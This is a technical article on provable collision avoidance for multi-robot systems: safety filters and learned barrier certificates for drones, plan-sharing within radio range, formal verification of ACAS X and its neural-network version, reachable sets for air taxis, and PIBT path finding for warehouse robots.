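The filter works with commands from any source, so it suits learning agents. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets remote users run their own code on a group of real robots. A filter of this kind corrects the users' commands more than 30 times a second. In one experiment, ten robots swapped positions with the filter on.

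A central filter needs more computation as the group grows. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, each with its own constraint. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the computation took 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, a third of the time available between commands. These figures exclude the time needed to collect every agent's state. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only nearby robots. They also give a decentralised version in which the robots divide the permitted commands among themselves.

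### When no command is safe

If drones respond immediately to velocity commands and start at safe distances, the quadratic programme always has a solution, because they can all hover, which leaves every *h* unchanged.

Real drones have momentum, so Wang and colleagues let each robot control its acceleration instead. They use a different barrier function, based on braking distance. If two robots can brake at *a*₁ and *a*₂, their closing speed must satisfy

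*c* ≤ √(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*d* − *D*))

Suppose the drones are again 3 m apart with *D* = 1 m, and each can brake at 2 m/s². The highest safe closing speed is 4 m/s, because their combined braking of 4 m/s² stops the approach in exactly 2 m. Here too, each drone's safety depends on the other. If drone 2 does not brake, drone 1 needs 4 m to stop the approach, but they are only 3 m apart, so they collide.

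With more drones, the constraints can conflict. A drone may have to brake to avoid the one in front and accelerate to avoid the one behind. Wang and colleagues note that as the group grows, there may be no commands that satisfy every constraint. This problem is central to air traffic with many aircraft. When it occurs, they fall back on emergency braking, which they prove is always available and avoids collisions.

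They tested the decentralised version on wheeled robots, using controllers designed to make them collide. All the robots avoided collisions and reached their goals, helped by a separate rule that detects and breaks deadlocks. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) used barrier functions to modify planned flight paths for quadrotors (drones with four rotors).

### Why a learned barrier function is not yet a proof

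An engineer who writes a barrier function by hand needs a formula for how the robots move and brake, and a good one can be hard to find for complicated machines. In *Learning Safe Multi-agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to act as barrier functions and learned the agents' controllers at the same time.

In this kind of training, a program samples many states and checks three conditions:

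- *h* is non-negative in states that the designer marks as safe;
- *h* is negative in states marked as unsafe;
- the controller's commands satisfy the rate condition.

The program adjusts the networks to reduce the violations it finds. If the finished networks satisfied the conditions everywhere, safety would follow by the same argument as before. But training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and a drone can fly into a state that the program never sampled.

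Sampling covers very little when a drone has several neighbours. In two dimensions, the relative position and velocity of one neighbour take four numbers, so a million samples allow about 32 values for each number. Six neighbours take 24 numbers, and a million samples are too few for even two values of each. A proof for the learned function requires verifying the conditions for every state in a region. The neural network verification methods in the platoon section are one possible way to do this, though further training would again require a new proof.

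Later versions, such as GCBF+ and DGPPO (Zhang et al., 2025), use graph neural networks. DGPPO also builds on a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The graph links each agent to the agents and obstacles within its sensing range. The network processes each neighbour separately and combines the results into a fixed-length list of numbers, so the same network works with two neighbours or ten. Designers can therefore train it on a small group and use it on a large one.

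This transfer relies on the large group producing local situations like those in training. Twenty drones will often crowd around one point in an arena where three rarely would. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on three agents, then added agents without enlarging the map. DGPPO and the other learned methods became less safe as the number of agents grew, and they were also unsafe early in training, before their networks had settled.

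### A fixed formula under a learned planner

In Guo and colleagues' method, a learned planner gives each agent a nearby target every eight time steps. At every step, a fixed formula turns that target into a command that avoids collisions.

The formula uses a slack variable μ, which records how much room an agent has left. For the drones 3 m apart in the earlier example, μ = 8, the same as *h*. All combinations of state and slack with *h* = μ form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the formula allows only motion along this surface. The slack can shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as μ does, so it never becomes negative. An agent that stays on the surface therefore keeps *h* at or above zero. (Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign for *h* and require a larger distance when agents approach faster, to leave room for braking.)

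Each command has three parts. The first cancels the effect of changes the agent does not control, such as a neighbour's movement. The second returns the agent to the surface after small numerical errors, and the third moves it along the surface towards its target. The agent calculates all three directly, without solving a quadratic programme. Guo and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes 9.4 hours with this direct calculation and 136.8 hours with a filter based on quadratic programming.

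They prove that if every agent starts on its surface, no agents ever collide. The theorem has demanding conditions:

- the agents adjust their commands continuously, not in steps;
- each agent knows the exact positions and velocities of its neighbours;
- the agents' motors can deliver the commands that the formula produces;
- no agent is at the limit of more constraints than it has directions of control, which means two for an agent in a plane.

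The last condition can fail when three drones surround another in the same plane. Knowing positions and velocities may also not be enough, because the required distance depends on the closing speed. Its rate of change therefore depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which the neighbour is choosing at the same moment.

The tests covered six simulated environments. For three of them, the table shows the percentage of agents that stayed safe throughout a run and, in brackets, the percentage that also reached their goals.

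| Environment | Simple controller | With the formula | With the formula and learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread (agents cover a set of goals) | 32.2 (32.2) | 97.6 (49.2) | 99.8 (87.3) |
| LidarBicycle (agents steer like bicycles) | 61.0 (59.2) | 97.2 (54.7) | 98.6 (64.7) |
| LinearDrone (drones in three dimensions) | 74.4 (40.0) | 99.6 (42.9) | 99.8 (93.7) |

The formula accounts for most of the gain in safety in these tests, but some came from the learned planner, which has no proof of safety. In LidarSpread, 2.4% of agents became unsafe with the formula alone and 0.2% with the learned planner added. The theorem applies to the formula with any planner, so both figures would have been zero if the theorem's conditions had held.

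Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to unmet conditions of the theorem. The simulation runs in discrete time steps, and agents only estimate their neighbours' states. Each agent also considers only its few nearest neighbours and obstacles, and sometimes has too many constraints at once. The method stayed close to 100% safe with up to 21 agents, although training used only three.

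The formula can also keep agents from reaching their goals. In LidarBicycle, 59.2% of agents reached their goals safely with the simple controller alone, but only 54.7% did once the formula was added.

### Training with a filter and flying without one

Gadipudi and colleagues use a central filter during training and remove it afterwards, so the finished policy needs neither a central computer nor communication. Switching off the filter is not enough by itself. In one test, three agents trained under it with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes without it.

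When an agent proposed a dangerous command, the filter replaced it with a safe one, so the learner associated the dangerous command with a good result. The filter also kept the agents out of near-collisions, so they never learned to recover from one.

To solve the first problem, Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, which learns only from commands that the agents carried out. For the second, they use a method they call filter distillation. They generate artificial states in which agents are about to collide, use the filter to compute the right commands, and train the policy to imitate them. No agent has to carry out these commands, so this part of training causes no collisions.

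The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, to show what each part contributes. All the policies were trained with three agents and tested in flight without a filter.

| Training method | 3 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0 | 7 |
| Distillation alone | 0 | 2 |
| Implicit Q-learning alone | 8 | 100 |
| Soft actor-critic alone | 98.3 | 100 |

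Distillation alone had the fewest collisions with 16 agents, but only 92.6% of agents reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method. The designer can shift this balance by changing the weight on distillation. Doubling the weight reduced collisions from 7% to 1.3% with 16 agents.

#### What the theorems cover

The main theorem bounds the harm that imperfect imitation can do when agents control their velocity. The filter keeps agents a margin ρ farther apart than they need to be to avoid a collision. Its barrier function *h* is the distance between two agents minus this larger separation, so they collide only if *h* falls below −ρ. If ν, the amount by which the policy breaks the rate condition, never exceeds *v*, then *h* never falls below −*v*/α, however long the agents fly.

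In the experiments, α was 3 per second and the margin between agents was 0.2 m. Two agents could therefore exceed the filter's limit on their closing speed by just under 0.6 m/s at every step without colliding. If each agent is responsible for half the limit, each can exceed its half by just under 0.3 m/s. This again requires every agent to keep to its own share.

The theorem requires ν to be small in every state the agents visit, but training measures an average error over sampled states. A further result uses this average to bound the probability of collision, provided the samples cover the states the agents visit. The reported figures give a weak bound. For one policy with five agents, it is around 4% to 6% per step for a single constraint. The bound for a whole episode is the sum of the per-step bounds, which exceeds 100% within 25 steps, while an episode can last 1,000. In tests, the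 policy collided in 0.7% of episodes.

The proof is even weaker for agents that control their acceleration. It includes an error term for the time between commands, and this term can use up most of the margin. In a simulated worst case, a sideways approach used 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for these agents. They also don't claim to guarantee that these agents train safely, although none collided in training.

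#### What only the tests show

With local sensing and no filter, the agents had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 600 with one agent and 1,200 with three. If we treat the three-agent episodes as independent, their true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.25% per episode. Agents trained with a rival method, which rewards them for respecting the barrier condition, collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same settings.

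Agents that could see the whole scene did worse than those with local sensing. With three agents and four obstacles, they hit obstacles in 7% to 8% of episodes because they cut through narrow gaps where the others waited. Because of this waiting, about 5% of the agents with local sensing did not reach their goals.

Gadipudi and colleagues then took policies trained with three acceleration-controlled agents and used them on groups of up to twenty. Groups of up to eight had no collisions. With twenty agents starting at random positions, 3.3% of episodes had a collision, and over 99% of agents reached their goals. Each agent needed 0.6 milliseconds to compute a command, regardless of group size.

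The researchers also flew small Crazyflie quadrotors in groups of three or five without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening. They had followed their commands accurately, so the mistake was in the policy's commands, which a filter that stays on can correct.

### Linking the planning range to the radio range

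Drones can also avoid collisions by sharing their plans, but when radio range is limited, a drone may not know about another whose plan crosses its own. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves how far ahead drones can safely plan. R3R is a planning method rather than a learned policy.

Every drone always follows a committed plan that is safe indefinitely. Under this plan, the drone flies towards the goal for a while and then switches to a backup manoeuvre that it can continue for ever, such as a small circle for an aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air. The whole plan must stay within a distance *R* of the point where the drone made it. If the drone cannot find a new plan that passes every check, it continues with the old one. This avoids the gap in dynamic shielding, where a new shield could start from a state with no safe action.

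The required radio range is

*R*_comm = 3*R* + δ

where δ is the minimum distance between drones. Two plans made at points at least 2*R* + δ apart can never bring the drones closer than δ. But when drone 2 makes a new plan, drone 1 may already have flown up to *R* from the point where it made its own. Any drone whose plan could conflict with drone 2's must therefore be within 3*R* + δ. Drone 2 only has to check the plans of drones within radio range, and the result is safe for the whole fleet.

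The theorem covers any number of drones, which can join at different times, and applies to many kinds of vehicle besides those with simple dynamics. It assumes that all drones have the same radio range, have the locations of the fixed obstacles and exchange messages instantly. It also assumes that no two drones within range change their plans at the same moment. If two did, each could check its new plan against the other's old one, and both new plans could use the same space.

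Vielmetti and colleagues tested R3R in simulation with up to 128 vehicles that flew at constant speed with a limited turning rate. The area was roughly 100 units wide and the radio range was 16 units, so each plan had to stay within about 5 units of its starting point. They ran each scenario five times, and all the vehicles stayed safe in every run. With 32 vehicles, making a new plan took 1.4 milliseconds on average.

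The safety proof does not guarantee progress. With 128 vehicles, 3% failed to reach their goals because a group deadlocked in a crowded area. New plans also failed more often as density rose, since each drone's committed plan reserves space that the others must avoid. A learned policy could propose the part of each plan that takes the drone towards its goal without affecting the proof, because R3R checks each plan before a drone commits to it.

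### Weak motors, late commands and wrong positions

The proofs depend on how quickly real drones can react and how accurately they can locate each other. A braking-distance barrier accounts for a drone's limited acceleration, but calculating it also requires the neighbour's acceleration limit. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) allows these limits to differ between robots. A robot that lacks some of its neighbours' motion parameters estimates them while running. The paper demonstrates the method on one large robot and three small ones.

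A filter also issues commands only at intervals. In the first example, the filter lets two drones 3 m apart approach at 1.33 m/s. If they hold that speed for 1 second, they end up 1.67 m apart, which is safe. After 2 seconds, they are 0.33 m apart and have broken the 1 m rule, although the speed was within the limit when they chose it. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that, for drones that control their velocity, a filter with a distance barrier stays safe if α multiplied by the time between commands is at most 1. In the example, this product is 1 in the safe case and 2 in the unsafe one.

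Late messages are harder to deal with, because a drone using R3R could check its plan against one that its neighbour has already replaced. Vielmetti and colleagues cite earlier work in which drones check their plans again before committing to them, but they leave realistic networks to future research.

Position errors effectively make the drones larger. If each drone's estimated position can be wrong by up to 10 cm, two drones that appear to be 3 m apart may be only 2.8 m apart, and the speed limit falls from 1.33 to 1.22 m/s. When they appear to be 1.2 m apart, they are not allowed to approach each other at all. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo et al., 2020) builds such errors into the constraints. The method can give worst-case guarantees as well as probabilistic ones, and it assumes only that the errors have some maximum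 size. A sensor that occasionally reports a completely wrong position could break that assumption.

Drones also need to detect each other early enough. Gadipudi and colleagues calculated that a sensing range of 2.5 m was just sufficient for their velocity-controlled agents. At that distance, each agent's half of the speed limit is 3.0 m/s, slightly above its top speed of 2.83 m/s, so a neighbour farther away cannot require it to slow down. In their real flights, a motion-capture system in the room measured the drones' positions, and the researchers have not yet replaced it with onboard sensors.

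## Aircraft: extending guarantees from two aircraft to many

Most of the vehicles discussed so far could stop and wait when nothing else was safe. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so two aeroplanes can reach a point from which no manoeuvre will keep them apart. To prove that they are safe, researchers have to identify that point in advance. They can do this for two aircraft, but for three or more the calculation is usually too large, and proving that each pair is safe does not prove that the group is safe. The guarantees in this section cover collisions, not delays.

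### A table of scores for every encounter

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains how ACAS X chooses its advice.

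ACAS X's designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process and computed a score for every advisory in every state, so the system does not learn by trial and error. The scores include a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, and a small penalty for each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. In flight, the computer looks up the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the highest score. There are 16 advisories for encounters with one other aircraft, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

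Because the scores are averages over possible futures, an optimal table can allow a small risk of collision to avoid many unnecessary alerts, just as the warehouse robot took a small risk to save a few steps.

### One climbs and the other descends

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height and both are advised to climb. If they climb at the same rate, they stay at the same height and collide, so they need opposite advisories.

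TCAS arranges this by radio. The first aircraft to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other has to take the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one reverses. This is a priority rule like the one at the crossing, except that it also relies on a message between the aircraft.

TCAS depends on aircraft receiving each other's messages and on pilots following its advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The proofs also have a gap, since they can assume that coordination succeeds. According to Jeannin and colleagues, an earlier TCAS proof by Lygeros and Lynch assumed that one aircraft would be told to climb and the other to descend, then derived how far apart they would pass.

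### Checking 648 billion table entries

To verify the table, Jeannin and colleagues first worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents a near mid-air collision. They then checked whether the table gives each advisory only inside its safe region.

Take a pilot who receives advice to climb at a rate of at least *v*_lo while another aircraft, the intruder, flies level towards her. The least she may do is accelerate upwards at a rate *a* until she reaches *v*_lo. If her climb rate is *v* at the start, after *t* seconds she has climbed at least

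*n*(*t*) = *vt* + *at*²/2 while accelerating, and *n*(*t*) = *v*_lo *t* − (*v*_lo − *v*)²/2*a* afterwards

Let *r* be the horizontal distance to the intruder, *rᵥ* the speed at which it shrinks and *h* the intruder's height above her. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every moment *t*,

|*r* − *rᵥt*| > 500 ft or *h* < *n*(*t*) − 100 ft

In other words, she is always either far enough away horizontally or high enough above. Suppose she is flying level at the intruder's height and is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. At the acceleration assumed in ACAS X, a quarter of gravity or about 8 ft/s², she needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. Adding the assumed reaction time of 5 seconds gives 10.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 ft/s, the advisory is safe only when they are at least about 9,000 ft apart. If the intruder descends at the same rate after the same delay,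 8.6 seconds are enough.

The researchers proved such regions correct with KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover used for the motorway proof. The proofs hold for any speeds, accelerations and reaction times, so they also apply to later versions of the table.

They then tested all of the roughly 648 billion states stored in one version of the table, which took a computer cluster 8 days. The first test was whether an advisory was safe if the pilot followed it forever. It covered the 196 billion states in which no earlier advisory was in force. In about 15 billion of these, the table's advice failed the test but another advisory would have passed.

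Many of these failures are harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The second test therefore also accepted advice that a later advisory could correct. Between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states (at most 0.14%) failed it, depending on how quickly and how hard pilots were assumed to react. This percentage does not measure collision risk, because the stored states are not equally likely in flight. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so some of the failures pose no danger.

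One failure in the first test shows how advice can cause the problem it should prevent. The own aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s. The intruder is 4,000 ft away and 600 ft higher, descending at 25 ft/s, and the horizontal distance shrinks by 200 ft every second. If neither pilot does anything, the own aircraft passes 560 ft above the intruder after 20 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the own aircraft climbs another 68 ft while the intruder descends 500 ft, and they pass 32 ft apart. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

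A failure of the second test is more serious, because no later advice can repair it. In one case, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 ft higher and descending faster. The table advises the lower aircraft to keep descending. Even the strongest descent that ACAS X can advise afterwards is too slow to escape the intruder, but an immediate advisory to climb would have worked.

The analysis assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed, so it does not cover an intruder following its own advisory. It checks the stored states but not the values interpolated between them.

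Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed this last assumption by modelling the encounter as a game. The intruder can change its vertical speed, and in one model its horizontal course, regardless of what the other pilot does. They proved that from certain states the own aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The intruder's acceleration must stay below a known limit, because a much more agile aircraft could force a collision whatever the other aircraft did. The game has only two players, and neither analysis covers the advisory that ACAS X reserves for encounters with several aircraft.

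### Replacing the table with neural networks

A version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores in less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same height. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

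Nobody can check such a network entry by entry, because its inputs vary continuously. Earlier certification tests had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a wrong output could still lie between them. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that covers all inputs in a region at once. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which units were passing their input on, the network would be a set of linear equations, but there are more than 10⁹⁰ combinations. The algorithm temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit needs repeated repairs. In the tests, the splits were nested far fewer than 300 levels deep, so many of the units never had to be split.

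The results were mostly positive:

- For 42 networks, the algorithm proved two properties which state that a drone never receives "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead.
- For one network, it proved that an intruder close by on the left always leads to the advice "strong right".
- For 41 of 45 networks, it proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. This took about 110 hours of computing, and the other four networks ran out of time.
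- For one network, it found an input that produced the wrong advice, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

The program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so even these results are not fully rigorous. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for verifying convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### From one output to a whole flight

A proof about single outputs does not show that the drone avoids a collision. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, and the network advises a strong right turn, then a strong left turn a second later, then right again. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the proven property at every step, but the drone hardly leaves its course and flies into the intruder. A proof of collision avoidance has to include how each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input. This is called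 closed-loop verification.

Many closed-loop tools calculate everywhere the aircraft could go over a fixed period, usually seconds rather than minutes. Their approximation errors build up along the way. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to prove safety for flights of any length by reusing the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved correct. They only had to check one statement about the network *g*:

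for every state *s* in the proven safe set, the advisory *g*(*s*) is one that the proof permits in *s*

If this holds, safety follows by the same induction as for a shield. But engineers check the network once, before the flight, and don't need anything to correct it in the air.

An accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, so the statement includes curved conditions, but most tools for verifying networks accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues split the statement into about 19,000 simpler problems that those tools can solve, whereas a naive method could have produced up to 39 trillion.

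They applied the method to networks for the vertical version of ACAS X, each with 270 ReLU units, assuming that intruders fly level. Each network is used after a particular previous advisory. Of the eight they checked, only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. In one unsafe case, the pilot has been climbing as advised when the network's next advisory reverses the climb into a descent, leading to a near mid-air collision 6 seconds later.

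The two positive results don't make the system safe. As soon as one of the safe networks issues a new advisory, a different network takes over, and that one may be unsafe. The check also left out "clear of conflict" advisories. When the researchers allowed intruders to climb or descend, they found failures in the two safe networks as well.

### The states from which two aircraft cannot escape

For vehicles without a ready-made table of advice, engineers can calculate the backward reachable set directly. This set contains all relative states of two aircraft from which they cannot keep the required separation, whatever either of them does. Outside it, they can stay apart if they cooperate. The set is the continuous-space counterpart of the states that a shield's algorithm marks as dangerous when it works backwards from a collision.

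Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, calculated such sets for air taxis, small passenger aircraft for trips within a region. For each relative state *s* they computed

*V*(*s*) = the smallest distance the two aircraft will ever have, if both do their best to stay apart

The backward reachable set consists of the states in which *V*(*s*) is below the required separation. A second function, *V*_worst, covers the case in which the other aircraft tries to get as close as it can. More states are unsafe under this function, because the own aircraft has to maintain separation without the other's help.

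The relative state of two air taxis at the same altitude consists of five numbers: two for position, one for the difference in heading and one for each aircraft's speed. Computing *V* took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A third aircraft adds a position, heading and speed, which makes nine numbers. A grid with 50 values for each number grows from about 300 million points to about 2 quadrillion. If computing time grew in proportion, one hour would become about 700 years. Other researchers have trained neural networks to approximate these larger sets, but certifying the approximations is an open problem.

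### Two neighbours that demand opposite turns

One shortcut is to compute the set for two aircraft and apply it to every pair. Suppose air taxi A flies north at 57 m/s and can turn at 0.1 radians per second, about 6° per second. Taxis B and C are 1,500 m ahead, flying south at the same speed and holding their courses. B's path is 300 m to the left of A's, and C's is 300 m to the right. The required separation is 1,500 ft (457 m).

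If A flies straight, it passes 300 m from both B and C, which is too close. To avoid B alone, A must move at least 157 m to the right. That takes a turn of just under 8 seconds, and A has more than 13 seconds before it draws level with B. To avoid C alone, A must move 157 m to the left, which is just as easy. A is therefore safe with respect to each neighbour considered separately.

But moving 157 m to the right brings A within 143 m of C. Passing outside C would require moving 757 m to the right, and even A's tightest turn moves it only about 600 m by the time it draws level with C. The same is true on the left. No turn keeps A far enough from both aircraft, although A has a safe turn when each pair is considered alone.

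In this example, B and C could solve the problem by turning away. Choi and colleagues give a harder example, in which three taxis all try to avoid each other. Every pair starts in a state that is safe for that pair, and two taxis working together avoid each other, but with the third present, the separation falls below the limit. Researchers call such a state a "leaky corner", and finding these corners without redoing the whole calculation for the group is an open problem.

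Choi and colleagues point out that the existing collision avoidance systems TCAS and ACAS X assume at most two aircraft in a conflict, and that air traffic planning normally prevents larger conflicts by spacing flights out beforehand. Dense air taxi traffic might not allow such spacing.

### Learning to keep out of three-way conflicts

Choi and colleagues train the aircraft to avoid having several close neighbours. They first calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which an aircraft can keep clear of a neighbour whatever that neighbour does. For air taxis with a required separation of 2,200 ft, this range is 4,600 ft. If at most one neighbour is inside it, the aircraft can cooperate with that neighbour while the others keep clear.

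The method has three layers:

1. A learned policy proposes an action. In training, it receives a penalty when more than one neighbour is within the conflict range and approaching.
2. If there are several neighbours, a second module picks the one with which a collision is most imminent.
3. A safety filter, which uses *V* to build a barrier function, corrects the action for that one neighbour.

The filter stays off for the first half of training, and the required separation then grows gradually from zero to its full value. Without this gradual start, the filter would restrict the aircraft so much that they would learn to be overcautious.

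The researchers simulated peak air taxi traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required separation of 1,500 ft. In one scenario, eight taxis merged into a single corridor. In the other, 16 taxis flew through two corridors that cross. The table shows averages over 25 runs. A near-collision is a recorded moment when taxis were closer than the required separation, not necessarily in contact.

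| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method clearly shortened journeys, but its effect on safety is less certain. At the crossing, it did hardly better than training without a filter. In the merging scenario, taxis trained with neither filter nor penalty spent less time with several neighbours in range (2.4%) than those trained with the full method (3.2%). None of the methods eliminated near-collisions.

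Small drones, which can stop, did better. With eight simulated drones, twice as many as in training, the method had no near-collisions. DGPPO, one of the learned barrier methods tested on drones earlier, had them in 9.1% of recorded moments, although it had to learn without a model of how the drones move. The researchers also flew three real Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints. Drones trained with the filter finished in 13 seconds, while drones trained without it but flown with it took 25 seconds. The filter kept one of the slower drones away from the others at a waypoint, so it missed the waypoint and had to go round again.

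Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft. The conflict range takes into account only an aircraft's own neighbours. Suppose A has one close neighbour, B, but B also has C on its other side. A relies on B to help avoid a collision, but B may have to manoeuvre to avoid C instead. Ruling this out would mean analysing every combination of aircraft, which takes too much computation. The learned policy makes such chains less likely but does not exclude them. The method also works only in two dimensions, and the researchers have not flown it on aircraft that must keep moving.

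Enforcing the "one neighbour" condition would reduce capacity. In a corridor with evenly spaced taxis, each taxi is equally far from the one in front and the one behind, so both must be at least 4,600 ft away. At 57 m/s, the corridor then carries about 150 taxis an hour. If taxis only had to keep the required separation of 2,200 ft, it could carry about 300.

### No settled separation rule yet

All these calculations start from a required separation distance, but aviation authorities have not settled on one for dense low-altitude traffic. Choi and colleagues found no single global standard for air taxis and took their range of 500 to 2,200 ft from the literature.

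The FAA's draft Part 108 rule would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the final version will set requirements for safe separation distances. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December 2026 and that a federal office has been reviewing it since 10 July.

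The draft does contain a priority rule. Drones would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft, according to Ray (2026) in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*. They would have to yield if the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or is flying in certain controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the comments in the first consultation concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Some commenters objected that priorities that change from area to area would confuse pilots.

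Such a rule settles which of two aircraft gives way, but an aircraft that must yield to two others at once can still need to turn in opposite directions, as in the earlier example. A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

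## Warehouse robots: avoiding collisions without deadlock

Warehouse robots, unlike aeroplanes, can avoid every collision by standing still. The harder task is to keep them moving so that they can make deliveries. One widely used planning method comes with proofs that its robots never collide and that, on suitable floor layouts, every robot reaches its goal.

### Two robots in one aisle

Suppose two robots face each other in adjacent cells of an aisle one cell wide. Both policies choose "forward", which would make the robots swap cells and crash, so a collision shield changes both actions to "wait". At the next step the robots are in the same positions. If their policies always choose the same action in the same state, the shield stops them again, and they never move. By preventing the crash, the shield has caused a deadlock, a state in which agents block one another and none can move. Robotaxis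 can get into a similar stand-off in a narrow street.

Suppose the engineers add a rule that a blocked robot backs up one cell and tries again. A and B back away, drive forward and meet in the same place. This is livelock, in which agents keep moving but make no progress towards their goals.

In their railway test, Adalat and colleagues ruled out deadlock by treating it as a safety violation, but hundreds of robots have far too many joint states for that method.

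### Priority inheritance with backtracking

Researchers call the task of planning collision-free paths for a group of robots multi-agent path finding. At every step, each robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and no two robots may share a cell or swap cells. Finding the best set of paths is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds them quickly for every large group. Warehouse robots also receive a new goal whenever they reach the old one, so planning must continue while they work.

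*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, PIBT, that plans only one step at a time. Every robot has a priority, which rises at each step until the robot reaches its goal and then drops. The robots choose their next cells in order of priority, and each one first tries the cell nearest its goal. If a lower-priority robot is in that cell, that robot temporarily inherits the higher priority and chooses next, so that it can get out of the way. If it has nowhere to go, it reports failure, and the robot trying to enter its cell backtracks and tries another.

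For example, suppose three robots share a floor of six cells, one of which holds a shelf.

| Cell 1: robot A | Cell 2: robot B | Cell 3: robot C |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4: empty | Cell 5: empty | Cell 6: shelf |

A is going to cell 3, B to cell 1 and C to cell 4. A has the highest priority and C the lowest. They plan the first step as follows:

1. A reserves cell 2, which is on its way to cell 3. B is there, so B inherits A's priority and chooses next.
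2. B can't take cell 1, because it would swap with A, and it can't stay in cell 2, because A has reserved it. Cells 3 and 5 are equally far from its goal. It happens to try cell 3, so C inherits the priority in turn.
3. C can't stay in cell 3, because B has reserved it. The only neighbouring cell without a shelf is cell 2, which A has reserved. C reports failure to B.
4. B gives up cell 3 and reserves cell 5, which is empty. It reports success to A.
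5. C stays in cell 3. A moves to cell 2 and B moves to cell 5 at the same time.

No robot moves until the whole chain has settled. Two robots can't reserve the same cell or swap cells, so they don't collide. In the worst case all the robots wait, which is also safe.

The calculation is fast because each robot considers only a few cells. On an ordinary laptop, PIBT planned complete journeys for 1,000 robots on a map with 43,151 open cells in at most 5 seconds. The robots' total travel time averaged less than 1.5 times the optimum. Only robots near each other interact, so a fleet could run the method without a central computer.

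### Where every robot reaches its goal

Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2019), in *winPIBT*, state the guarantee precisely. Suppose every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of at least three cells that visits no cell twice. Then every robot reaches its goal within

*D* × *N* steps

of receiving it, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two cells and *N* is the number of robots.

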